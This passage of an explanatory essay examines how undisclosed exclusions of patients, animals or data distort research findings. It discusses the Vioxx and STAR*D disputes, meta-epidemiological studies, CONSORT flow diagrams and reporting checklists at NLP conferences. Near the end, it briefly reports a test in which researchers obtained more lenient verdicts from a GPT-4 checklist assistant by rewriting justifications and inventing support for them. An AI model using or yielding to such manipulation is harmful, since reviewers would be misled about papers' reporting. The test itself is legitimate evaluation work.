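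The cut-off is a weaker excuse for not telling readers about the three heart attacks. An internal memorandum shows that at least two authors knew about them by July 5, 2000, at least two weeks before they sent the journal the first of two revisions and four and a half months before publication. They had time to add a sentence. The editors also found, from a computer diskette, that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000. Curfman told HealthDay that a Merck editor had deleted the data.

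The additional heart attacks had been public since 2001, when the FDA released updated data. The journal's editors saw the data then but assumed the authors had learned of the heart attacks too late to include them. The editors changed their minds only in November 2005, after lawyers in the Vioxx litigation obtained the memorandum by subpoena.

A flow diagram would not have revealed the problem, because the trial kept the three patients in its analysis as people who had not had a heart attack by the cut-off. Readers needed the date on which counting stopped for each outcome, and the number of events known to have occurred after that date. A benchmark paper could likewise account for every item and still omit some of the harmful answers.

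### STAR*D

STAR*D, short for Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression, enrolled 4,041 depressed adults at 41 American clinics. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid $35 million for it. Everyone began on the antidepressant citalopram, and those who did not recover could try up to three further treatments. No group received a placebo. In a 2006 summary article, the investigators put the cumulative rate of remission, meaning almost no remaining symptoms, at 67%.

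The investigators reached the 67% figure by imagining 100 patients who never drop out. On the first treatment 37 recover, leaving 63. The second treatment had a remission rate of 30.6%, which adds 19 more, and the third and fourth add 6 and 5. The calculation assumes that patients who left the study would have recovered at the same rate as those who stayed. The investigators stated this assumption in the body of the article and called the result "theoretical", but the abstract gave 67% without the qualification. In 2009 the institute's director wrote that roughly 70% of participants had been in remission after up to four treatments.

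In *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the patient-level data and found 1,089 remissions among 3,110 eligible patients (35.0%). They changed the outcome measure, the eligibility rules and the handling of dropouts at the same time.

The study's protocol had named the Hamilton scale as the primary outcome. Assessors who did not know where patients were in their treatment scored it by telephone, and a score below 8 counted as remission. For the summary article, the investigators instead used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic. The article did not mention that the protocol had ruled out using clinic assessments as research outcomes. The investigators justified the choice partly by saying that the questionnaire had not guided treatment decisions. But *Evaluation of Outcomes With Citalopram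 for Depression* (Trivedi et al., 2006), the study's paper on the first treatment, lists the questionnaire among the measurements that physicians relied on.

The eligibility question concerns 931 patients. A clinic coordinator had scored each of the 4,041 patients at 14 or more on the Hamilton scale at enrollment, but the independent telephone assessor scored these 931 below 14 or recorded no score for them. The investigators excluded them from the first-treatment paper but included most of them in the summary article. Of the 931, 99 had a telephone score below 8, so they met the definition of remission before treatment began.

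The summary article also left out 370 people who never returned after their first visit. Pigott and colleagues argue that they should have been counted as not recovered, following the investigators' own rule for missing final scores. Another 125 patients had reached remission on the Hamilton scale before starting their next treatment. The reanalysis counts their recovery at the earlier step and excludes them from the later ones.

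For the first treatment, the original and revised results on the Hamilton scale are very close. Trivedi and colleagues found 790 remissions among 2,876 patients, or 27.5%. The reanalysis found 794 among 3,110, or 25.5%. The rate is lower almost entirely because the reanalysis includes 234 more eligible people in the denominator, who never came back. Most of the dispute is therefore about how the investigators combined the steps in the summary article.

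| How remissions were counted | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|
| Summary article, assuming nobody drops out | 67% |
| Summary article's rates, applied to the patients who entered each step | about 51% |
| Reanalysis, using the questionnaire where the final Hamilton score is missing | 41.3% |
| Reanalysis, Hamilton scale only | 35.0% |

The 51% comes from multiplying the summary article's remission rate at each step by the number of people who took that step (3,671, then 1,439, 390 and 123), adding the results and dividing by 3,671. It may be slightly high, since a patient who counted as recovered at one step could have gone on to another and been counted again. On this calculation, about half of the fall from 67% to 35% comes from dropping the assumption that everyone stayed, which is not an exclusion. The change of scale and the eligibility rules account for the rest.

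The investigators, Rush, Trivedi and colleagues, replied in December 2023 with _The STAR*D Data Remain Strong_. They write that the summary article was a secondary report, which the journal's editor had asked for, and that using other measures in such reports is accepted practice. They preferred the questionnaire because patients completed it at every visit, whereas the Hamilton score was usually missing for patients who dropped out. They argue that counting all those patients as failures is very conservative, because some leave after they have improved. They also object that the reanalysis used "post-hoc criteria" to remove 941 patients, many of whom had improved a great deal, from a study meant to be inclusive.

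Their point about missing scores is a good one. The final Hamilton score was missing 1,330 times across all the treatments, and the 35% rate comes from counting each as a failure, so it is the lower worst-case bound, as defined in the previous section, for the patients analysed. Pigott and colleagues used the questionnaire to fill the gaps and found 195 more remissions, which gave them 41.3%. The inclusiveness argument also has some merit for patients who were in the 931 only because nobody had recorded a telephone score, since they had met the enrolment threshold at the clinic.

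The figure of 941 is less persuasive. It adds up the removals at four levels of treatment, so it can count the same person more than once. It also includes a net difference of 561 patients at the first level, where the reanalysis removed 795 people whom the summary article had included and restored 234 whom it had left out. The label "post-hoc" is also only partly fair. The protocol did not specify who had to be excluded at the start of the study and at each new treatment, as Pigott and colleagues acknowledge, but they took their rules from the investigators' own earlier papers.

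Rush and colleagues also find the 35% implausible. They subtract the 28% who recovered on citalopram and conclude that only 7% more could have recovered on the next three treatments, which they say their published results disprove. But most patients never reached those treatments, so the percentage who recovered on them looks low when it is calculated from everyone who started the first. The reanalysis has 295 later remissions, which is 9.5% of the 3,110 people who started the first treatment and 26% of the 1,134 eligible people who started a second.

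_Restoring STAR*D_ (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later reanalysis of patients who added a second drug to citalopram, gives a better idea of what the eligibility rules did on their own. It excluded 124 people whom the original analysis had included, about a fifth of the total. Of these, 54 were in remission before the second drug began. Remission on the Hamilton scale fell from 29.7% to 25.0% with one added drug and from 30.1% to 25.8% with the other. These changes were modest for so many exclusions, and the two drugs still looked equally effective. The published remission rate for the first of these added drugs had been 39.0% when measured by the questionnaire.

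The depression study came under scrutiny because Pigott persisted. After publishing several criticisms, he and his colleagues announced in 2019 that they would redo the analysis under an initiative for correcting misreported trials. They first asked the original investigators whether they wanted to do it themselves. The investigators replied that the data were in the public domain and that they had no interest in a reanalysis. The National Institute of Mental Health granted access to the data that July, and the results appeared in 2023, 17 years after the summary article.

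The investigators had already published the eligibility changes, so flow diagrams could not have exposed them for the first time. Both 2006 papers included a chart of patient numbers, and a note in the summary article explained that its 3,671 patients included people whom the first paper had excluded. Pigott and colleagues say the article did not disclose this clearly, which is fair because the note is easy to miss. A careful reader in 2006 could still have found that the denominator had changed, but would have needed the patient-level data to work out the effect and the protocol to spot the banned outcome measure.

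## Studies across many trials: how much exclusions shift results

Researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of trials to measure how exclusions affect results in ordinary trials, not just notorious ones like the sulfinpyrazone trial. Some of these comparisons found that trials with exclusions exaggerate the benefits of treatment by a worrying amount, while others found no clear difference.

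### How a meta-epidemiological study works

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of the same treatment. A meta-epidemiological study starts from a collection of meta-analyses. Within each one, researchers split the trials into two groups by a feature of their methods, such as whether the investigators left randomised patients out of the analysis, and measure how far the two groups' results differ. They then average those differences across the collection.

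Because of this sorting, researchers compare trials of a painkiller only with other trials of that painkiller. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reviewed 24 studies of this kind. They left out any that hadn't matched trials this way, because a difference in results between unmatched trials might only reflect the different treatments tested. Even after matching, trials with exclusions may be older, smaller or more carelessly run than the rest.

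The usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the comparison group, so if the outcome is a bad one, a figure below 1 means that the treatment helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sets of trials test the same drug against a placebo, and that each row below covers 1,000 patients:

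| Patients | Relapsed | Did not relapse | Odds | Odds ratio against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, in both sets of trials | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | – |
| Drug, in trials that analysed everyone | 160 | 840 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Drug, in trials that left patients out | 136 | 864 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Dividing 0.63 by 0.76 gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.83. A ratio below 1 means that the trials with exclusions showed a larger benefit than the trials without them.

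The 17% exaggeration that researchers often infer from 0.83 is in the odds ratio. In this example, the number of relapses prevented per 1,000 patients rises by 60%, from 40 to 64. If the drug had no effect, a bias of the same size would make it appear to prevent 28 relapses per 1,000.

### Trials that depart from intention-to-treat

Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues (2015), in *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials*, found a ratio of 0.83 in real trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.97. They searched for systematic reviews and drew a random 5% of the records for each year from 2006 to 2010, which led them to 50 meta-analyses containing 310 trials. They then grouped the trials by what the investigators described, which was a standard intention-to-treat analysis in 84 trials, some departure from it in 118, and neither in 108.

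Only seven of the 118 trials that departed from the standard analysis used the word "modified". The most common departure, in 89 trials, was to set a condition about treatment, such as analysing only patients who had taken at least one dose. In 56, the investigators required at least one measurement after treatment began. The ratio of 0.83 compares these 118 trials with the 84 standard ones. After adjustment for sample size, funding, blinding and several other features, it was 0.80 (0.69 to 0.94).

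Exclusions probably do not account for all of that gap, because the departing trials excluded few people. Among trials with any exclusions, the median share excluded was 3.4% in the departing group and 4.2% in the standard group. In the example above, with the placebo group's relapse rate unchanged, dropping 34 of the 1,000 patients on the drug would lower their rate from 16.0% to 13.6% only if 29 of the 34 had relapsed. Exclusions were that lopsided in the sulfinpyrazone trial, but this seems very unlikely in the average trial.

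Adjusting for whether a trial had exclusions also left the ratio almost unchanged, at 0.81. Abraha and colleagues suggest that exclusions may bias results more in trials that depart from intention-to-treat than in standard ones. Alternatively, investigators who depart from intention-to-treat may also make other choices that favour the treatment, which the adjustments did not capture.

### The same trials with and without their exclusions

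Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing each trial twice, once with the excluded patients and once without. Both results come from the same trial, so differences in funding, blinding or quality cannot explain a gap between them. *Investigating patient exclusion bias in meta-analysis* (Tierney and Stewart, 2004) did this with individual patient records from 133 cancer trials, covering 21,905 patients in 14 meta-analyses. It compared an intention-to-treat analysis of everyone randomised with an analysis of only the patients the original investigators had kept.

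The investigators had excluded patients in 92 of the trials (69%), removing 0.3% to 38% of those randomised. Most of the excluded patients were ineligible or had not followed the protocol, and more of them tended to come from the treatment group. In individual trials, the exclusions did not clearly favour either side. In the meta-analyses, however, results based on the remaining patients tended to favour the new treatment (P = 0.03).

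These two findings are compatible because a small bias is hard to detect in one trial, where chance affects the result more than the exclusions do. Pooling many trials averages out the chance variation but leaves a shared bias in place, much as enlarging a filtered benchmark does. The exclusions also often made results vary more across the trials in a meta-analysis.

The shifts were modest in most of the cancer meta-analyses. They may be larger elsewhere, since investigators who keep complete records and share them for reanalysis are probably more careful than most.

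Other researchers have compared intention-to-treat results with per-protocol results, which cover only participants who met the entry rules and followed the trial's plan. Mostazir, Taylor and colleagues (2021) found larger treatment effects with per-protocol analysis, in *Per-Protocol analyses produced larger treatment effect sizes than intention to treat*. Abraha and colleagues cite an earlier review of trials that used both methods, in which the per-protocol estimates were also higher on average. Per-protocol analysis is an especially risky kind of exclusion because it removes people partly for how they behaved during treatment, so these findings may not hold for milder kinds, such as removing patients who entered by mistake.

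### A bias that changes direction

Exclusions can also make a treatment look worse. *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, 2009) covers 167 trials of treatments for osteoarthritis of the hip or knee, grouped into 14 meta-analyses. The outcome was patient-rated pain. Only 39 trials had analysed every patient. The other 128 either excluded some patients (a median of 7.2%) or gave too little information to tell whether they had.

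Pain is scored on a scale, so the researchers measured the difference in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning a larger benefit in the trials with exclusions. The average difference was −0.13, with a confidence interval of −0.29 to 0.04, so it could be zero. If the estimate is right, the difference is a quarter to a half of the benefit of a typical osteoarthritis treatment.

The difference varied widely between treatments. For chondroitin, a food supplement, trials with exclusions showed a benefit 0.82 standard deviations larger than trials without them. For anti-inflammatory creams and gels, the benefit was 0.35 smaller in trials with exclusions. Five of the 14 differences were statistically significant, and in four of those the trials with exclusions showed the larger benefit. On average, trials with exclusions showed a benefit 0.59 larger for complementary treatments and 0.01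 larger for conventional ones. Nüesch and colleagues caution against attributing this gap to the type of treatment, because the complementary treatments also tended to have large apparent benefits and inconsistent trial results, and 14 meta-analyses are too few to separate the effects of these features.

They also recalculated each meta-analysis using only the trials that had analysed everyone. The estimated benefit shrank in ten and grew in four, and six lost statistical significance. But the median number of trials per meta-analysis fell from 11 to two, so some of those changes could be due to chance.

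The variation matters more than the average to someone reading a single report. If the bias follows a bell curve across medical questions, the spread Nüesch and colleagues estimated would put 95% of the differences between about −0.65 and 0.39. The same calculation with Abraha and colleagues' adjusted results gives ratios of odds ratios from about 0.46 to 1.4. A reader who knows only that a trial excluded patients therefore cannot correct its result by a standard amount.

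### Studies that found no clear average bias

Page and colleagues concluded that the influence of attrition on trial results is unclear. Ten of the 24 studies in their review examined attrition, but each defined it differently, so Page and colleagues did not combine the estimates. Some found exaggerated benefits and others found the reverse.

The largest contrast in their review is between Abraha's study and BRANDO, a project that merged the data from seven earlier meta-epidemiological studies. BRANDO compared trials that had lost more than 20% of their participants with trials that had lost fewer, and found a ratio of 1.07 (0.92 to 1.25). Despite the trialists' rule of thumb about losses over 20%, the trials with the heavier losses did not show larger benefits on average. Their results could still have been wrong, since errors in opposite directions would cancel out in an average.

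Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health*, looked at 287 trials in 17 meta-analyses and found no significant difference for any of the weaknesses they examined. For incomplete outcome data, the difference was −0.09 standard deviations (−0.26 to 0.07). They suggest they may have had too few good trials to compare against. That explanation is weaker for incomplete outcome data than for most of the other weaknesses, because they rated 141 trials, about half, at low risk of bias for it. The wide interval is more likely due to the small number of meta-analyses.

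Page and colleagues converted differences in standard deviations to ratios of odds ratios by multiplying by 1.814 and taking the exponential. Doing the same here puts the results on one scale:

| Study | Trials compared | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraha and colleagues, adjusted | Departed from intention-to-treat, against standard | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| Nüesch and colleagues | Exclusions or unclear, against everyone analysed | 0.79 | 0.59 to 1.08 |
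| Hartling and colleagues | High or unclear risk from incomplete data, against low | 0.85 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| BRANDO, from Page and colleagues | Over 20% lost, against 20% or less | 1.07 | 0.92 to 1.25 |

On this scale, the child-health study agrees with the two that are usually cited as evidence of bias, though it was less precise than Abraha's. BRANDO is the exception, and its definition differed most from the others. Its comparison group could include trials that had excluded up to a fifth of their patients, and it counted people who moved away as well as people the investigators chose to remove. Deliberate exclusion may distort results more than the total amount of loss does, but nobody has tested that directly across these collections.

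ROBES, a much larger study, had inconclusive results for incomplete data. In *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials*, Savovic, Turner and colleagues (2015) used 2,815 trials in 256 meta-analyses. Sample size cannot explain the uncertainty, because the sample was large enough to detect exaggeration in trials with poor or unclear randomisation (a ratio of 0.91) and in those with poor or unclear blinding (0.87). Savovic and colleagues relied on risk ratings that many reviewers had made for their own purposes, and they acknowledge that those reviewers may have applied the criteria inconsistently. Incomplete data is probably the hardest item to rate consistently, because the reviewer has to judge how much loss matters and whether the reasons for it are harmless.

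Confounding can also affect the estimates. Staff who know the next treatment assignment can bias a trial separately by steering healthier patients into one group. In the osteoarthritis trials, 38% of those that analysed all patients had adequately hidden the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, compared with 19% of those with exclusions. Adjusting for this changed the average difference only from −0.13 to −0.11, so it was not the main explanation there. The evidence has grown slowly since these studies appeared. A 2022 review of trial-quality measures, *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool*, relied on Abraha's study alone for its figure on intention-to-treat.

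### When "no exclusions" means poor reporting

These comparisons depend on identifying the trials that had no exclusions, which is difficult because investigators often don't report exclusions. In 1996, Schulz, Grimes and colleagues documented the "exclusion paradox" in a survey of published trials in obstetrics and gynaecology. The trials that reported no exclusions were probably weaker than those that reported some, because careful investigators are more likely to track and report the patients they lose.

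The trials that Abraha and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Investigators who described a departure from intention-to-treat published a flow diagram in 43% of trials, compared with 8% for those who didn't mention intention-to-treat. Yet the second group appeared to have no exclusions in 51% of comparisons, against 24% for the first. Trials in the second group were also older and smaller. They are unlikely to have been better at keeping their patients, especially since the ones that did report exclusions had lost a median of 7.4%, the highest of any group.

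Counting trials with unreported exclusions as complete makes the bias look smaller than it is. If exclusions exaggerate benefits by a true ratio of 0.80, and two-fifths of the trials with "no exclusions" in fact had some, both groups contain biased trials and the observed ratio is about 0.87. If the trials with unreported exclusions were more biased than those with reported ones, with a ratio of 0.60, the observed ratio would be 0.98 and the effect would seem to disappear. This may be why Schulz and colleagues found little difference in 1995 when they compared trials that reported exclusions with trials that appeared to have none.

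The label "intention-to-treat" is not a reliable guide either. Of the comparisons that Abraha and colleagues put in the standard group, 44% came from trials with exclusions. Nüesch and colleagues ignored such labels and looked at patient numbers instead. They found explicit confirmation in only seven of their 167 trials that everyone was in the analysis and that nobody had changed groups.

Some reports in prominent journals have the same gap. Akl, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*, examined 235 trial reports published between 2005 and 2007 in five leading general medical journals. Every trial had a statistically significant result on an outcome that matters to patients. The researchers wanted to know how many of those results would stay significant under different assumptions about the people lost to follow-up.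 In 31 reports (13%), the investigators did not say whether they had lost anyone, so readers have no number to use in such a calculation.

### Missing animals

Reporting is worse in animal research, where experiments are small and each lost animal affects the results more. Holman and colleagues, whose simulation showed how removing a few animals can create a false effect, also surveyed 100 papers on stroke and cancer, containing 522 experiments. They tried to compare the number of animals in each paper's methods section with the number in its results, but for more than half of the experiments, the papers didn't give enough information.

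The two numbers differed in 53 experiments. The authors gave exact numbers and reasons for the losses in only one of 15 cancer experiments and 13 of 38 stroke experiments. In 25 of the 53, at least a quarter of the animals were lost. Papers that revealed losses were also more likely to describe blinding, which fits the pattern in human trials, where researchers who report missing subjects tend to be more careful.

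Experiments that reported matching numbers of animals in their methods and results had the largest median effects in both fields, at 0.84 standard deviations for cancer and 1.42 for stroke, although they ought to be the most trustworthy. Holman and colleagues suspect that some authors wrote the methods section after the experiment and listed only the animals that remained, but they had no original plans to check this against. They also found that treatment and control groups differed in size in more than two-fifths of the experiments, and the treatment group was more often the smaller one. Researchers usually plan equal groups, so the difference may reflect animals that died from the treatment or that someone removed.

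More recent papers are no clearer. Hogue, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical practice and transparent reporting in the neurosciences*, reviewed 241 articles from 2017 to 2019 on rats and mice with stroke, brain injury or Parkinson's disease. For 60% of the articles (weighted for journals that appeared more than once), they could not tell whether any animals had died or left the experiment. Authors gave details of deaths during treatment in 43 articles. In fewer than half of those, they used the partial data from the dead animals or acknowledged that leaving it out might bias the result.

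### The effect of hiding exclusions

Most of this research measures the effect of excluding subjects, and very little of it examines the effect of not disclosing those exclusions. Separating the two effects would require comparing experiments with similar exclusions, some disclosed and some not. Undisclosed exclusions are hard to find, and the few available comparisons are weak.

Holman and colleagues made one such comparison among the 53 animal experiments with detected losses. The median effect was 0.97 standard deviations in experiments with unexplained losses and 0.67 in those with explained losses. We would expect this pattern if people hide exclusions that helped their result, but with so few experiments, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (P = 0.343). The comparison also concerns missing explanations rather than hidden losses, since anyone could find the losses by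 comparing the two sections of the paper.

Kjaergard and colleagues in 2001 and Balk and colleagues in 2002 compared human trials by how well they reported dropouts, whether or not any had occurred, and found trends in opposite directions. Abraha and colleagues provide another indirect comparison. Trials that described a departure from intention-to-treat showed the same average benefit as trials that did not mention intention-to-treat, with a ratio of 1.00. But the interval ran from 0.75 to 1.33, and the trials that did not mention it differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of not reporting.

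The most direct evidence comes from antidepressant trials. Melander and colleagues found that in company-sponsored trials comparing serotonin reuptake inhibitors with a placebo, the drugs did better in per-protocol analyses than in intention-to-treat analyses. According to Nüesch and colleagues, many of the published reports gave only the more favourable per-protocol results.

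## Whether reporting rules changed what researchers disclose

The CONSORT guidelines have recommended a flow diagram in reports of randomised trials since 1996. By 2004 most trials in leading journals had one, though the diagrams were often incomplete. How much of this was due to CONSORT is less clear. Reporting checklists made little difference when researchers tested them in randomised trials, and many authors at machine-learning conferences treat theirs as a formality.

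### How many trials publish a flow diagram

*Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* (Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues, 2011) examined 469 trial reports from the second half of 2009, all in core clinical journals, and found a flow diagram in 263 (56%). The share was 62% in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 29% in the others. Hopewell and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if its instructions to authors referred to it, although some journals require authors to follow CONSORT and others only mildly encourage it.

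*Value of flow diagrams in reports of randomized controlled trials* (Egger and colleagues, 2001) found diagrams in 51% of 207 trials published in 1998. The figure in the later sample, eleven years on, was 56%. This small rise may understate progress, because the earlier study covered only five general medical journals, while the later sample included many specialist ones.

Individual journals changed much more. Toerien, Brookes and colleagues (2009), in *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs*, reviewed 133 trials published in six major journals in late 2004. They found at least a partial diagram in 79%. Four of those journals also appear in a count of trials from 1999 that Hopewell and colleagues cite:

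| Journal | Trials with a diagram, 1999 | Trials with at least a partial diagram, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 95% | 31 of 31 |
| *JAMA* | 86% | 25 of 25 |
| *BMJ* | 28% | 15 of 15 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 13% | 17 of 39 (44%) |

The same guideline was available to all four journals, so the differences probably reflect what their editors insisted on.

### What the diagrams leave out

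Many published diagrams omit the exclusions they are meant to show. Hopewell and colleagues checked 236 diagrams from parallel-group trials, in which each group receives a different treatment over the same period. Only 18 were complete. The median diagram had seven of 17 items missing or unclear. The number of people randomised appeared in 98% of diagrams, but only 54% gave the number analysed, and 33% gave reasons for exclusions from the analysis.

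The researchers then took 54 reports with incomplete diagrams and searched the rest of each article for the missing details:

| Information | Reports giving it in the diagram | Reports giving it in the diagram or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number assessed for eligibility | 43 | 44 |
| Number who received the assigned treatment | 22 | 33 |
| Number lost to follow-up | 37 | 43 |
| Number in the main analysis | 27 | 51 |
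| Number excluded from the main analysis | 20 | 48 |
| Reasons for those exclusions | 18 | 42 |

The search took a median of six minutes per article. Most authors had therefore disclosed their exclusions from the analysis, but readers had to search for them. Disclosure was worse for the number of people who received the assigned treatment, which 21 of the 54 reports did not give clearly anywhere. Hopewell and colleagues did not search the 206 reports without a diagram, where disclosure may well be poorer.

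Trial reports seem to have improved in how often they cover the earliest stage, which matters most for datasets. A study of four leading journals found the number of people assessed for eligibility in 52% of diagrams from 1999 and 2000. Toerien and colleagues found it in about 60% of reports from 2004, and Hopewell and colleagues found it in 81% of diagrams from 2009, though the samples are not strictly comparable. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that trialists may have begun to collect the number because journals were asking for it.

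### Why comparing journals cannot show cause

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review, the largest comparison of journals that do and don't endorse CONSORT. The review gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared the journals on 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and the difference was significant at the 1% level for five of them. Their trial reports were 81% more likely to describe adequately how investigators had concealed upcoming treatment assignments.

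Participant flow was not among the five. The estimate for it favoured endorsing journals, but the difference could be due to chance, even though 16 evaluations covered this item and no other item was covered by more.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so even the significant differences may have other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that endorsement has no effect, and that well-funded trials with their own data managers publish a diagram 70% of the time and other trials 20% of the time. If well-funded trials make up 84% of the reports in endorsing journals and 18% of those elsewhere, 62% of reports in endorsing journals will have a diagram, compared with 29% in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues found the same gap, but in this example it comes entirely from where the well-funded trials were published.

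Comparing reports from before and after a guideline's publication avoids this problem, but reporting may have been improving anyway. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, a survey of trials of inulin-type fructans (a kind of dietary fibre), found improvement on 15 of 36 items after the 2010 revision of CONSORT. The odds that a report included a flow diagram were 13 times higher after the revision, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 93. But CONSORT had already recommended the diagram for 14 years, so the 2010 revision is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

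### Randomised trials of checklists

Randomising manuscripts can separate the effect of a checklist from the quality of the journal. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) did this at *PLOS ONE* in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They tested a checklist for ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal research that many journals endorse. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to normal handling or to an email telling authors to complete the checklist and give the page where each item appeared. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know the trial existed.

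The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the normal group and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a manuscript belonged to, scored each one on 38 items. No manuscript complied fully. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant items in the normal group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

The only item that improved significantly was the description of how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting. It was adequate in 52% of manuscripts handled normally and 74% of those with the checklist. These details are easy to add and unlikely to weaken a paper's findings.

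The share of manuscripts that adequately reported excluded animals barely changed, from 12.6% with normal handling to 14.5% with the checklist. Given the sample sizes, the true improvement is unlikely to be more than about seven percentage points. Unreturned checklists do not explain the result, because authors returned them for 301 of the 332 manuscripts, and only 45 of those 301 (15%) reported exclusions adequately. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

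The trial had to correct for testing many items at once, so it could have missed modest gains. For example, the share of manuscripts stating whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, but this comparison was exploratory and had no significance test.

A second randomised trial had a similar result for CONSORT. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) involved 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Authors revising a manuscript received either a tool for drawing the flow diagram or the same tool plus a checklist tailored to their type of trial. Authors with the checklist reported 51% of the items under study and those without it reported 47%, with a confidence interval for the difference of −2 to 10 percentage points.

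The researchers excluded 127 of this trial's 324 manuscripts after randomisation, mostly because those manuscripts turned out not to report randomised trials. This made the trial less precise than planned. In about a fifth of the remaining manuscripts, authors had also chosen the wrong version of the checklist for their study. The tailored checklist may therefore have some benefit that the trial could not detect, but probably not the 15-point gain its designers had hoped for.

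### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have begun to require checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large attempt, at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Researchers had to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper and again if it was accepted. Under a new policy, the conference also expected, but did not require, researchers to share their code for accepted papers on new algorithms.

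Code sharing rose from under 50% of accepted papers in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. The checklist may not have caused the increase, because the code policy was introduced at the same time. Another conference, ICML, reached 67% that year by strongly encouraging authors to share code. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers themselves.

On the checklist, about 40% of authors said they had provided code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code, but the gap suggests that a "yes" can't be assumed to be accurate. "Not applicable" answers may also be unreliable, since authors gave this answer about error bars for 36% of papers, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

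One item on a checklist for natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, was an explanation of "any data that were excluded, and all pre-processing steps". Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Among submissions with new datasets, 91.4% of authors said they had included this explanation.

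That is far above the 15% that independent assessors found in the animal papers, but the two figures measure different things. An author could answer "yes" after describing how they cleaned the text, without counting or even mentioning what they had removed. The conferences also required authors only to complete the checklist, so a paper could go forward even if every answer was "no". Authors answered "yes" to every question in about 6% of submissions. Reviewers accepted these papers less often than average, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors answered this way just to complete the form.

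There is some evidence that the checklist helped. On eight of ten items, authors in 2020 and 2021 claimed higher reporting rates than researchers had found by reading 50 conference papers from 2018. But this comparison favours the later papers, because it sets their authors' claims against a manual check. Magnusson and colleagues also found that the rates hardly changed over the period they studied, and concluded that any early improvement had stalled.

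Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed checklists to make authors more accountable for their answers. EMNLP, one of the main language-processing conferences, did so in 2025 with a newer checklist, which includes a question about the number of examples in a dataset but none about exclusions. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the answers for 3,214 papers. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations required for "no" answers were missing or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude test, because a short explanation can be adequate.

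The contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 6%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. For instance, some said they had not used or created any datasets, code or models, then said they had documented them.

### Rules that are harder to satisfy with a tick

Editorial checking is the most obvious difference between the *PLOS ONE* experiment and more successful efforts. Hair and colleagues contrast their result with the *Nature* journals, where reporting improved after editors made a checklist compulsory at the first revision and actively enforced it. The *Nature* evidence comes from before-and-after studies, which are weaker than randomised trials, but Hair and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Cobo and colleagues (2011) in which reporting improved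 when reporting guidelines were part of peer review.

NeurIPS now enforces its checklist more strictly, but mainly by checking that papers include one. Under its current instructions, which *Lost in the Request* (2026) reproduces, the conference rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Authors must also briefly justify every answer, and the conference publishes the answers with the paper. Reviewers are supposed to take the checklist into account, but checking each answer against a long paper is a lot of work.

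Software could do some of that checking. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare checklist answers with the text of 234 volunteered papers. Over 70% of the authors who answered a follow-up survey found the tool useful, though some complained that it made errors or was too strict. In a separate test, the researchers got more lenient verdicts by rewriting the justifications and inventing support for them. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but any checker that relies on the author's own account could still be manipulated this way.

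A required figure is easier to enforce because an editor can see at once if it is missing. In the WebCONSORT trial, Hopewell and colleagues gave both groups a tool for drawing a flow diagram, and 85% of manuscripts in one group and 86% in the other included a diagram. The earlier survey found diagrams in 62% of reports in endorsing journals. The tool may have helped, but the trial had no group without it, and the manuscripts came from different journals and later years than the survey's reports.

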